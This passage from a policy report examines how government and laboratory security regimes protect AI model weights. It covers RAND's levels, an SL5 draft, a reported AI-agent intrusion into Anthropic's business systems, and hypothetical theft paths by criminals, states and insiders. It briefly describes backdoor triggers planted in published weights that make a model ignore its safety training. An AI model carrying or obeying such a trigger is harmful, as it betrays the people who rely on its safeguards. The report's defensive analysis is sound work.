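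This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly harm legitimate use. The first group is probably right for an internal research model with a few hundred users. For a consumer chatbot, a limit this tight would not work without a different design.

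*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing a model's answers so that a data centre can set a lower limit on outgoing data. This would help protect weights because text compresses far better than they do. The strongest model would sit behind the tightest limit and send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full reply. This could work for text, but would help much less with pictures and video.

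If prevention fails, a hidden mark in the weights could help the owner recognise a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues found that such marks require few resources and survive further training, but did not test deliberate attempts to remove them. A mark could show when and where the theft happened, but finding it would not undo the theft.

### From a framework to a standard

RAND offered its levels as a rough guide, not as a standard to audit against. Several groups have since started writing standards. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It published its first draft a year later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings,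 chips and staff vetting.

The draft builds on the catalogue of controls behind NIST's baselines and lists what a laboratory would need to add or change. All work on a protected model takes place on a network with no outside connections. This network contains "weight enclaves", small isolated areas that hold the weights and the few programs that must read them. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed, and uses hardware to limit how much data can leave. Researchers do much of their other work in the wider isolated network.

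Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some protections are still missing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, although the versions for AI chips were not ready for production in 2024. Commercial chips now offer some of its protections. But on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on a separate processor in the host computer, and the manufacturer does not claim security against physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so laboratories would have to press their suppliers now.

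It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's powers and records. The draft proposes five tiers of staff clearance, which it describes as the closest a private company can get to government vetting. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between two sites against the most capable states, even with encryption devices from two makers in series.

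The draft covers training, research and internal use, but a network with no outside connections can't serve customers over the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites for running finished models. The design divides each site into separate parts and connects them using data diodes (links physically able to carry data in only one direction) and communication rules that engineers have mathematically proved correct. It is still a proposal, but it is much more specific than what RAND could offer in 2024.

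Government guidance is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, NIST released a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. It analyses threats to data centres that train and run AI models, looks for gaps in their security and makes basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) links the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The programme for a NIST workshop in July (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the task force's draft.

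These documents fill a gap in existing data-centre standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that those standards do not define weights, or the intermediate versions a laboratory saves during training, as critical data. Laboratories therefore either treat an AI cluster like any other data centre or invent their own controls.

Some of the missing pieces may need public money and facilities. Nevo proposes a national programme to reach the top security level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He led RAND's 2024 work, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance, but the idea has support elsewhere. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in a 2026 report that guidelines for protecting weights come with a prototype in a government facility.

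### What laboratories commit to

RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) says that many frontier laboratories now use the standard set by Nevo's work. RAND is describing its own influence, but company policies partly support the claim. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework, for example, used RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

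Anthropic has its own scale. In May 2025 it applied its "ASL-3" security standard to Claude Opus 4, with measures that included limits on outbound data and two-person approval for access to weights. ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, whereas stopping insiders is one of SL3's main purposes. It also excluded state programmes that specifically target the company.

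It is harder to establish what laboratories actually do, because they have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. This was one person's estimate, and it is now more than a year old. If it was right, most laboratories were then two or three levels below what RAND thinks is needed to defend against a top-priority state operation.

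A company that grades its own security under such commitments may also be too generous, a problem Australia's auditors found with self-assessment. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, to inform similar arrangements for AI developers. The Task Force's draft and NIST's recommendations are voluntary.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

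In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software. They reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages.

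Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it did not affect the weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The company also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

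The case shows the value of keeping weights away from ordinary business systems. A company with thousands of employees and dozens of software suppliers will probably suffer an intrusion somewhere. If the weights had been on a file server that sales staff could reach, the same weakness might have exposed them. When the weights are properly separated, an intruder in the sales system has to start almost from scratch to reach them.

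But Cathedral's findings concerned business systems, so the case did not test the defences around the weights. Even if the weights are kept on separate systems, a foreign intelligence service could use stolen pay records and private messages to learn which engineers have access to the weights, who is unhappy and who needs money. It would need this information to bribe or extort staff, and RAND's experts rated both methods among the most promising for a state.

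### The cost to research

AI researchers constantly change code, move data, install new tools and look inside models to see how they work. The upper security levels slow down or forbid much of this. RAND acknowledges that SL4 reduces productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. Many popular debugging tools would violate even the SL3 rules, because they give the user full access to the weights.

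The SL5 draft could hinder large training runs most. It requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the outbound limit to be moved on encrypted drives. Developers who train one model across several sites exchange huge amounts of data throughout training, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make this infeasible. A laboratory that adopted the rule alone could fall behind its rivals. This may explain why company security teams want stronger protection but try not to slow development, as the newsletter writer multipliercg reports in *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

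Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless only a few dozen people have access, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces can ease much of the conflict. A researcher who can fine-tune a model through a narrow interface loses some flexibility but doesn't need a copy of the weights. The argument is convincing for routine work but less so for research that needs new ways of looking inside a model, because someone has to build and check each new interface first.

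Another reply is that a laboratory can confine the strictest rules to its most dangerous models. Under the SL5 draft, lower-risk models and many experiments stay outside the enclaves. The Task Force also wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than operate at that level today. They would pay for suitable buildings and chips early but put off most of the daily inconvenience. The risk is that a company will wait too long, because it may not know that a state has made it a top target, and six months is ample time for a theft.

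Engineers may also be able to remove some of the conflict through design. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) reports on a RAND exercise that treated the data centre as a factory, with fixed software, restricted physical inputs and few people on site. It concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential, and that designers can balance security against usability if they consider users' needs from the start. But this was a design exercise, and a data centre with fixed software suits a finished model much better than an experiment that changes every day.

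Security also protects the lead that laboratories hope to gain by moving quickly. A laboratory that spends a billion dollars to get six months ahead gains little if a rival state copies the result in nine days. How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a theft is and how much harm it would do, and nobody has good figures for either. A laboratory will also tend to accept too little delay, because much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people.

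Even perfect protection of the weights would not keep a laboratory's ideas secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the organization's approach to cover research insights. An insight may fit in a sentence, so limiting outbound data would not prevent its theft. The stronger measures restrict remote work, travel and communication, which many researchers would find harder to accept than a slow network connection.

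## How far do the three baselines go towards protecting weights?

An agency that fully met any of the three baselines could probably stop ordinary criminals from stealing a model's weights over the internet, but it could not rely on the baseline to stop a foreign state that had obtained a researcher's log-in. The Essential Eight would do almost nothing to stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive. The Japanese and Korean rules offer some protection against this if the agency gives the weights a high enough grade.

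### Measure by measure

ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* matches each requirement to a control in ASD's Information Security Manual, not to RAND's levels. RAND ties its levels to American government standards. SL3 includes NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, SL4 includes the strictest American baseline for unclassified cloud services, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence. Each of these is one item on a long list of measures, so RAND evidently doesn't expect even a demanding government baseline alone to protect weights from a state.

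The table below is this reference's own comparison, and its rows list the main kinds of measure RAND recommends for protecting weights. "Required" means at least a basic form of the measure applies wherever the institute keeps the weights. "Partly" means the measure covers only some people, machines or grades of information, or the rules set a goal and leave the details to the institute.

The table uses the internal standard of NITE, the Japanese product-testing agency, to represent the Common Standards, though NITE's standard may be stricter than the national text in places. ASD Essentials draws its principles from ASD's manual, according to Information Age, so the ASD Essentials column rates those principles. ASD's *Cyber security principles* (2025) calls, for example, for encrypting stored and transmitted data and controlling data that passes between security domains. ASD's *Cyber security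 principles* (2026) also covers detecting incidents. Each principle is rated "partly" at most, because organisations choose how to meet it. ASD's *Information security manual March 2026 changes* (2026) tells organisations to use controls proportionate to their size and complexity. The detailed actions in ASD Essentials may go further than the principles.

| Measure | Essential Eight, Level Two | Essential Eight, Level Three | ASD Essentials | Common Standards | NIS regime |
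|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Partly: mainly administrators | Partly: also a second factor for data stores | Partly: a goal | Partly: by grade | Partly: by grade |
| Outbound control | Absent | Absent | Partly: a goal | Partly: top grade stays offline | Partly: gateways between networks or grades |
| Insider screening | Absent | Absent | Partly: a goal | Absent | Partly: background checks on some staff |
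| Hardware protection | Absent | Partly: administrators' computers | Absent | Partly: separate machines for the top grade | Partly: separate machines on some networks |
| Supply chain | Absent | Absent | Partly: a goal | Partly: contractors, and equipment where needed | Partly: security products |
| Physical security | Absent | Absent | Partly: a goal | Required | Partly: protected zones |
| Monitoring | Partly: internet-facing servers | Partly: all servers and workstations | Partly: a goal | Partly: each body sets its own rules | Partly: mainly the edge of the network |
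| Adversarial testing | Absent | Absent | Partly: exercises | Partly: penetration tests at some bodies | Partly: trials |
| Source | Australian Signals Directorate, maturity model | Australian Signals Directorate, maturity model | ASD, manual's principles | NITE's standard and IPA's audits | NIS rules and evaluations, and ETRI's internal rules |

Although many cells under the Essential Eight are marked "absent", its rules are the most exact of the three, and some are stricter than RAND would recommend at a similar level. RAND does not recommend strict lists of approved programs until SL4, while the Essential Eight requires some application control from Level One. Level Two's phishing-resistant log-ins resemble the security keys that RAND recommends at SL2.

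Level Three requires administrators to work from specially secured computers, with Windows features that keep log-in secrets in a protected part of memory. This hardware protection makes it harder to steal an administrator's credentials, but it does not protect the weights while a Linux cluster is using them.

The Australian logging rules have a similar limit. Agencies must record log-ins, the use of administrator accounts, the programs that application control allows or blocks, and the commands that users type, but they don't have to record when files are opened. A program could therefore read every weight in a model without creating a record that the baseline requires. At SL2, RAND calls for a log of all sensitive interactions with the weights and monitoring of copies across the network.

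The backup strategy, one of the eight, can work against weight security. Agencies must back up data according to its importance, so valuable weights will probably exist in at least two places. RAND recommends keeping few copies, because a thief needs only the least protected one. Level Two stops most accounts from accessing other users' backups, but backup administrators still can. An agency could meet both aims by keeping a single encrypted backup under the same restrictions as the original.

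Korea has the strongest general control over outbound data. Someone sending a terabyte through a separated network's gateway would stand out. This control is still weaker than SL4's hardware limits, and an institute that put its weights in the open grade under N2SF would lose most of the benefit.

Japan's offline rule for top-grade information is stricter than requiring a gateway. Japan also has the clearest physical rules. Its supply-chain rule is more flexible. NITE may require proof that nobody tampered with equipment during development, but only "where necessary".

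### Three attempts to steal one model

A hypothetical Australian agency is at Level Two on all eight strategies. It keeps a one-terabyte checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training, on a Linux research cluster. Researchers log in through internet-facing servers, and the checkpoint is on internal storage that several projects share. Another internet-facing server sends datasets to partner institutes at up to 10 gigabits a second, fast enough to move the whole checkpoint in about 13 minutes.

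This agency is already more careful than some AI laboratories. *Security*, a 2025 talk, said that developers at these laboratories sometimes still kept weights on their own research machines and laptops, which Level Two does not forbid.

#### A criminal with a known flaw

The criminal scans the internet for servers with a published vulnerability. Exploiting old vulnerabilities can still be lucrative. RAND cites SamSam, ransomware that attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified in 2010 to 2012, and that had reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018. An agency that met Level Two's patching deadlines would have fixed such flaws years earlier, and patching on time will by itself stop most criminals.

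If the criminal gets in before the agency installs the patch, application control should stop them running their own software on the log-in server, although they may be able to misuse programs already there. The agency also has to analyse the server's logs, which may reveal the intrusion.

The internal servers are easier to attack. At Level Two, the agency has a month to patch their operating systems, even for critical flaws, and does not have to control which programs run on them or analyse their logs. The criminal still needs an account that can read the checkpoint, but if they get one, no Level Two measure limits how much data they can send out.

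A criminal who reached the storage would be more likely to encrypt it and demand a ransom. Tested backups would limit the damage from that attack. Level Three would make the internal stage much harder, because it extends application control, log analysis and the 48-hour limit for fixing critical flaws to internal servers.

#### A state with a researcher's log-in

A foreign intelligence service first has to get a researcher's log-in. Level Two's phishing-resistant log-ins stop fake log-in pages from working, but the service can instead infect a computer the researcher uses and take over the session once they log in. The Essential Eight protects the agency's own workstations, but it may not cover a visiting scientist's laptop. According to RAND, the breach at the password manager company LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after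 a patch was available.

Once inside, the service can do whatever the researcher can do. Level Two closely restricts administrators but does not limit which files ordinary users may read. If everyone on the project can open the checkpoint, the service can too. ASD (2010) advises that requiring users to provide a second factor to open an important data store hinders intruders. The maturity model requires this only at Level Three, and an intruder who had taken over the right session could get past it.

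The service could also run its own code on the compute nodes to shrink the file, because Level Two doesn't require application control there. It would then send the checkpoint out through the data-transfer server. The agency has to analyse that server's logs, and an unfamiliar destination might look suspicious. But scientists send large files every week, the transfer takes minutes, and ASD has set no deadline for "timely" analysis. The agency would probably notice the theft only after the weights had gone, if it noticed at all.

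A Japanese institute that had put the weights in its top grade would stop this attack much earlier, because a log-in from outside can't reach an offline machine. In a Korean institute with separated networks, the service would have to reach the work network and then move the weights through the gateway. Neither defence helps if the institute treats the weights as ordinary research data and leaves them on a connected cluster.

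#### An insider with a drive

None of the eight strategies stops an employee who works on the model from copying the checkpoint and taking it home. The employee is already allowed to open it. They can copy it to an office computer in a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, then move it to a portable drive. They use their own log-in and approved software, and they don't need administrator rights.

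Level Two requires central logging of the commands users type, so a copy command could still appear in the records. But the agency does not have to analyse logs from workstations or internal servers at that level, and might find the entry only in an investigation months later. Level Three requires this analysis, which gives the agency a better chance of noticing the copying, although a researcher copying a large file may look entirely normal.

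ASD (2025) lists insiders who steal data as a separate threat from outside intruders. To counter insiders, it recommends first controlling removable storage and connected devices, then adding checks that stop sensitive data from leaving through the web or email. Neither measure is among the Essential Eight, so adopting both would not change an agency's maturity level.

The Japanese rules do more. NITE's managers must decide which devices may connect to workstations and keep out the rest, and staff must follow a set procedure for portable storage. The standard does not say how to keep devices out, so the rule might stop the employee if the computer enforced it, but not if it were only an instruction. Entry checks at controlled areas could also catch someone leaving with a drive, but drives are small and the standard does not call for searches.

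Korean institutes' own device controls may detect the drive, although the NIS found such controls poor at central ministries. ETRI's background checks on foreigners would not help against a Korean thief.

### Where the regimes fall on RAND's scale

The following placements are estimates based on which attackers each regime would probably stop. They assume full compliance, which few Australian agencies report. RAND offers its lists of measures as benchmarks and accepts that an organisation may reach the same goal in a slightly different way, so a missing measure does not by itself rule out a level here. Under a strict reading of RAND's cumulative levels, a regime missing even one SL1 measure would not reach SL1.

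The Essential Eight at Level Two falls between SL1 and SL2. It is meant to stop attackers much like the professional opportunists of SL2, but it lacks several measures that RAND expects at SL1, including basic security training, encryption of the weights where practical, and a check on the reputation of new software. It also lacks a general rule limiting people to the access they need. SL2 adds guarded data centres and a ban on keeping weights on local devices.

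A well-run agency will have some of these measures anyway. RAND notes in its report on protecting research insights that the measures at its lower security levels closely match good industry practice. Other parts of Australian policy also cover some of the measures, so an agency that follows all of that policy may well reach SL2.

Level Three reaches roughly SL2. Analysing internal logs and patching faster could defeat some of the criminal groups that SL3 covers, but SL3 is also meant to stop insiders, and the case above shows that Level Three does little against them.

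ASD Essentials is harder to match to a security level because two institutes could meet the same principle with very different measures, and an institute's cluster could have a different rating from its office network. A good implementation probably reaches SL2, and a thorough one might come close to SL3. ASD might add guidance that fits AI better, since iTnews reported in June that the series could eventually treat AI agents as a separate security domain.

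Japan's Common Standards would probably protect weights in the middle confidentiality grade at a level somewhere between SL1 and SL2. The range is wide because institutes write so many of their own rules. Weights in the top grade would be offline, which is mainly a feature of SL5 in RAND's scheme. Being offline would protect them from many outsiders who could break into an SL2 system. The overall level would still be near SL2, because the rules do not require background checks, approval from a second person or a tight limit on how many people can copy the weights.

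The NIS regime probably comes closest to SL3, at least where an institute still separates its networks or puts the weights in a restricted grade. It combines a supervised route for outgoing files with tested security products, some background checks and outside monitoring. But the Korean rules don't clearly require SL3's screening of all employees or its narrow interfaces to the weights. A reasonable estimate is therefore SL2 with some SL3 features.

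Any of these estimates could be wrong by a level. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, so the lower end of the scale is fairly reliable. A larger source of doubt is that an institute may apply its baseline less carefully to its research cluster than to its email. It is safer to conclude that none of the regimes reaches SL4, the level meant to withstand ordinary operations by leading state agencies, because none requires hardware limits on outgoing data or encryption of the weights while a chip is using them.

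The placements may also get worse even if the rules stay the same. RAND defines its levels by what attackers with given resources can do, and Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more capable. If one person with $10,000 can soon do what used to take a team of ten, a network that meets SL2 today will no longer meet it.

### Is the comparison fair?

Governments did not write these baselines to protect AI models, so it would be unfair to fault the baselines for not doing so. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the Essential Eight a minimum set of preventative measures and tells organisations to add others where their environment warrants it. The comparison is still useful because an agency can truthfully report Level Two even if anyone on a project can take its most valuable file, the model weights, and a minister who sees only the maturity level would not know this.

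The table arguably understates Australia's requirements, since it compares one part of Australian policy with broader Japanese and Korean rules. The Protective Security Policy Framework also covers security clearances and buildings, and ASD's manual contains far more controls than the eight strategies do. Including all of these would change several "absent" cells to "partly". It would probably not change the insider's case much, because the strictest of these rules generally apply to classified information, and a checkpoint from an ordinary research project may not be classified.

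RAND's scale can also make the task look harder than it is for a research institute, because it was written for companies that have to run their models online for customers. An institute with one checkpoint and thirty users can move the model to an isolated network, or limit what leaves the cluster, without losing customers. Scientists on other projects would object to a cluster-wide limit, but the institute could move the checkpoint to separate storage and limit only what leaves there. Some of the missing measures would therefore be much easier for an institute to adopt than for a company.

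Agencies may go further than the baseline, and some do. But an agency will add protection for weights only if somebody there recognises their value and has the money to act. Most Australian entities have not yet reached Level Two, so there is little reason to assume that many have gone beyond it to protect one file on a cluster.

A stronger argument for baselines is that they make higher security cheaper. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it is important to have well-built foundations, which let a security team see what is happening on its network and apply stricter measures more effectively. Some parts of the Essential Eight are foundations of this kind. The fortnightly search for devices can find a forgotten server that holds an old copy of the weights. Level Two also requires administrators to work through "jump servers", intermediate machines that control access to other systems,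 and an agency could add a second person's approval at that point. RAND generally recommends doing one level well before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply.

This argument holds best up to about SL3. Beyond that, a laboratory needs separate hardware and a different kind of building, and good patching doesn't reduce the cost of either. RAND advises organisations that need a high level within a few years to start on the slowest measures at once, alongside the basics. An institute that expected to hold dangerous weights in three years would lose time if it put off those measures until it had reached Level Three on every strategy.

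The last objection is that a compliance regime may draw effort away from the asset that matters most. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can shift an organisation's attention from its own needs to a fixed list. According to its *Essential Eight guideline*, the Queensland Government had a related concern that the maturity model was too inflexible, and chose to assess how effective the controls are, based on risk.

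Level Three has 11 requirements for Microsoft Office macros and none that limit how much data may leave the network. An agency moving up from Level Two must also remove old Windows components and secure its administrators' Windows computers. These are sensible improvements for an office, and they make an intruder less likely to reach the cluster. The agency could also take an afternoon to restrict access to the checkpoint to the 20 people who need it, but this would not raise its maturity level.

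RAND also warns that an organisation can follow an overly flexible framework and remain insecure. Geoscience Australia had considerable freedom to accept its own risks, and it left critical patches uninstalled for weeks. An agency that used its weights as a reason to neglect ordinary patching would make attacks easier for criminals and might still not stop states or insiders. It would be better to reach Level Two first, then restrict and isolate the weights, and only then spend money on Level Three's macro rules.

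## Which weights do state institutes hold, and what stronger rules could cover them?

Research institutes in Japan and Korea have published most of the language models they have announced, so anyone can download them. The clearest exception is a large model at NICT, the Japanese communications institute. In Korea, the models most worth stealing will probably belong to companies that the government funds. Australia's CSIRO does not appear to have trained a large general-purpose model. All three governments have classification rules that could cover weights, but few of the existing models would qualify.

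### The models

| Body | Main models | Are the weights public? | Baseline for unpublished versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICT, Japan | A 208-billion-parameter Japanese model and smaller joint models | The joint models are; the largest apparently isn't | Common Standards |
| AIST, Japan | Swallow, with a Tokyo university; also hosts other bodies' training | Yes | Common Standards |
| RIKEN, Japan | Fugaku-LLM, with universities and companies | Yes | Common Standards |
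| National Institute of Informatics, Japan | The LLM-jp series | Mostly; the largest is due by March 2027 | None mandatory, except on AIST's machines |
| ETRI, Korea | Eagle and Safe LLaVA | Yes, at least in part | NIS rules |
| KISTI, Korea | KONI | Yes, in many versions | NIS rules |
| Korea's sovereign model programme | Models by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage | Several are | Private-sector law and project conditions |
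| CSIRO, Australia | Small specialised models | Some are | None mandatory |

NICT spent the year to March 2026 training a Japanese model with 208 billion parameters, or weights. At 16 bits per weight, the file would be about 416 gigabytes. NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*, a summary of the project, also describes three smaller models it developed with the Tokyo company Preferred Networks. The company has published these on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but NICT mentions no release of the 208-billion-parameter model. The institute has also trained many trial models, including two in early 2025 with 8 and 16 billion parameters, according to NICT's *LLMの事前学習のための学習環境の構築や環境検証のための小規模なモデルの開発*. Old trial versions matter less than the main model, but staff can easily forget where they stored them.

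NICT trained the large model on ABCI, a supercomputer that AIST operates, so AIST's storage held the weights at least during training. Both institutes must follow the Common Standards. AIST has already had a serious insider case, which led a court to convict one of its former researchers in February 2025 of leaking trade secrets.

The LLM-jp project is an open community of more than 2,600 researchers, organised by the National Institute of Informatics (NII). In April 2026, the project published two models with about 9 and 32 billion parameters, which it also trained on ABCI. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"* announces larger models due by March 2027, the biggest with 332 billion parameters. An April timeline from the education and science ministry, MEXT (2026), lists that model at 305 billion and shows that pre-training had begun. LLM-jp has since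 added a 33-billion-parameter model to its public list.

Until the project publishes its largest model, the rules that protect the weights depend on where the file is stored. AIST has to protect a copy on ABCI under audited rules. NII appears to be outside those rules, so if the developers downloaded the weights to NII's own servers, no mandatory baseline would cover that copy.

RIKEN's best-known language model is Fugaku-LLM, which it trained with universities and companies on its Fugaku supercomputer. The group published the 13-billion-parameter model in 2024.

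Korea's institutes have also published many models. KISTI, which runs the science sector's monitoring centre, develops a science language model called KONI. By spring 2025, the project's KONIexp account on Hugging Face listed 203 models, many with names that look like the settings of individual training trials, so KISTI had published even intermediate versions that a company would normally keep private. It is also working on an AI "co-scientist" (KISTI, 2026). ETRI offers six vision-language models for download and has published a small preview version of its Korean language model, Eagle. It plans to extend Eagle to handle images and sound as well as text after 2026.

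The largest Korean models belong to companies. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in a government competition to build a national model, and that the science ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027. According to Lee Mi-na of the newspaper Edaily, Korean firms have been putting their biggest models on Hugging Face one after another. Any unpublished versions are held by the companies, which come under the science ministry and KISA rather than the NIS. The government's security conditions for publicly funded research may add some requirements.

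In Australia, CSIRO (2024) reported on the country's ability to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. CSIRO has published smaller models of its own, such as one that drafts chest X-ray reports. Because it is a corporate entity, it would not have to meet the Essential Eight even if it trained a large model.

### Do published weights need protecting?

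Secrecy is pointless for weights that anyone can download. LLM-jp also publishes its training text, tuning data and tools, and the ministry funds the work to make generative AI more transparent. Keeping these models in an isolated data centre would be expensive and would defeat the purpose of building them.

The same argument covers some unpublished models. A foreign state gains little by stealing a model if it can download a better one free. In November 2026 Eom Yeol, the science ministry's head of AI policy, said the best Korean model scored 47 in an independent comparison, while the best Chinese model scored 60 and the best American one 63 (Ahn 2026, *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*). The best models with public weights are Chinese. A thief who stole LLM-jp's largest model in early December 2026 would get it less than four months before its planned release.

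This holds only if the thief wants general ability. A weak model can still be valuable if its developers trained it on data nobody else has, such as a government's records of flaws in its own networks. A model can also reproduce passages of its training text, so weights trained on medical records may need the same protection as the records.

Korea is developing the kind of model that governments might well want to restrict. The science minister announced a security model for the public sector in July (Lee, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, 2026), and a consortium led by Naver Cloud later won a government project to build a foundation model for cybersecurity (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). A model that finds vulnerabilities for defenders can usually find them for attackers too. Anthropic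 withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, and a Korean ministry could reasonably do the same with a model that was good enough at hacking.

Training data can be worth more than the weights, because a thief can use it to train a better model. In the year to March 2026, NICT built a 44.3-terabyte training set from 70 billion Japanese web pages. For an earlier set, its staff reviewed 2.75 million sentences by hand to train a filter that selects useful text. The full 44.3 terabytes would take more than 13 months to transfer at 10 megabits a second, so a limit on outgoing data would protect the set well. The filter is far smaller, and a thief could copy it in minutes. NICT also used synthetic data from Preferred Networks, so a leak could harm a partner that had no control over the institute's security.

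Code and lab notes matter for a similar reason. NICT found that data quality, data quantity and training settings often changed a model's performance in ways its researchers had not expected. A record of which settings failed could save a rival months of computing.

Publication makes integrity more important, because if an intruder alters the weights before release, everyone who downloads them gets the altered version. The change could be a back door, such as a phrase that makes the model ignore its safety training, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. An intruder who steals the password or access token for the institute's Hugging Face account can alter the weights without reaching the cluster. Institutes can publish a digital signature for each file so that users can check their copies, but this helps only if the institute signed the right file and kept the signing key safe.

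The three governments already agree on part of this. Australian Signals Directorate (2025) guidance on AI supply chains, which Korea's NIS and Japan's NCO co-signed, warns that pre-trained models and outside datasets can bring existing compromises into an organisation. The warning also applies to the governments' own institutes as users. KONI, for example, builds on Llama, which Meta published.

### Australia's protective markings

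The Australian government marks information by how much harm its disclosure would do. OFFICIAL: Sensitive is for limited damage to a person or organisation. PROTECTED is for damage to the national interest, SECRET for serious damage, and TOP SECRET for exceptionally grave damage. The agency that creates the information chooses the marking. Model weights are information, so an agency could mark a checkpoint PROTECTED without a change to the law.

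Training data is the most likely reason for weights to be classified. If a defence laboratory trained a model on SECRET documents, it would have good reason to treat the weights as SECRET, since the model might reproduce the documents' contents. An agency could also classify a model because of its capabilities, but someone would have to test them and estimate the harm from a leak. A language model that CSIRO trained on public web pages would be unlikely to qualify.

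The marking determines which controls in the Information Security Manual apply. The Australian Signals Directorate labels each control with the types of system it covers, from non-classified to TOP SECRET (*Using the Information security manual*, 2025). Before a system goes into use, an assessor checks its controls and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The Essential Eight has no such step, and agencies usually grade themselves on systems already running.

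The agency's own staff or an independent specialist from the government's Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) can assess systems up to SECRET. ASD's assessors, or people ASD delegates, assess TOP SECRET systems. According to Cybernion's *What is the ISM*, the security policy requires an IRAP assessment, and another within 24 months, for outsourced and cloud services that hold information marked from OFFICIAL: Sensitive to SECRET.

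Classification also adds vetting, which the Essential Eight lacks. Anyone with continuing access to PROTECTED information needs at least the lowest level of security clearance, and higher markings require deeper checks. Networks for SECRET and TOP SECRET work are separate from ordinary ones, and special gateways control what passes between them. Together these measures would usually stop the foreign intelligence service with a stolen log-in, and make it much harder for the employee with a portable drive to steal a model.

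This would restrict who could join a research team and slow its work. Clearances normally require Australian citizenship, so a foreign doctoral student could not work on the model without a waiver, and vetting for the higher levels can take months. New software has to come in through a controlled process. Cybernion reports that since June 2026 the manual has also included a control that disables direct access to outside data for AI models on classified systems. Scientists could still test the model, but couldn't let it search the web for papers.

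The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has been adding rules on AI to its Information Security Manual quickly. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* describes how the June 2026 edition treats AI as something to protect, a participant in writing software, and a tool for defence. The additions deal mainly with integrity and safe use. ASD's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) introduced controls for checking the source and integrity of weights and training data. ASD also told organisations to limit how often users can query a model and to hide its exact confidence scores. Both measures make it harder to imitate a model using its answers, but neither stops someone copying the file that contains the weights.

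The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) include a register of AI agents, threat hunting every three months, and penetration tests every six months instead of once a year. Backup systems must have a separate log-in for administrators, which addresses one weakness in the Essential Eight's treatment of weights. None of the December or September additions sets a rule for keeping weights secret, so an institute must rely on the manual's general controls and choose a marking that brings in the stronger ones.

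The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) describes the manual as a framework that organisations apply through their own risk management. The Protective Security Policy Framework makes the manual binding on non-corporate entities. The rules for classified work would apply to CSIRO mostly through agreements with the departments that own the information, so they might not cover a model CSIRO trained for itself.

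### Japan's clearance law

Japan's newest classification law, the Act on the Protection and Use of Critical Economic Security Information, took effect in May 2025. It covers information about critical economic infrastructure, meaning essential services, such as electricity and telecommunications, and the supply of important goods. A minister can designate this information if it isn't public and a leak could harm national security. Each designation lasts up to five years, and the minister can renew it, normally for up to 30 years in total.

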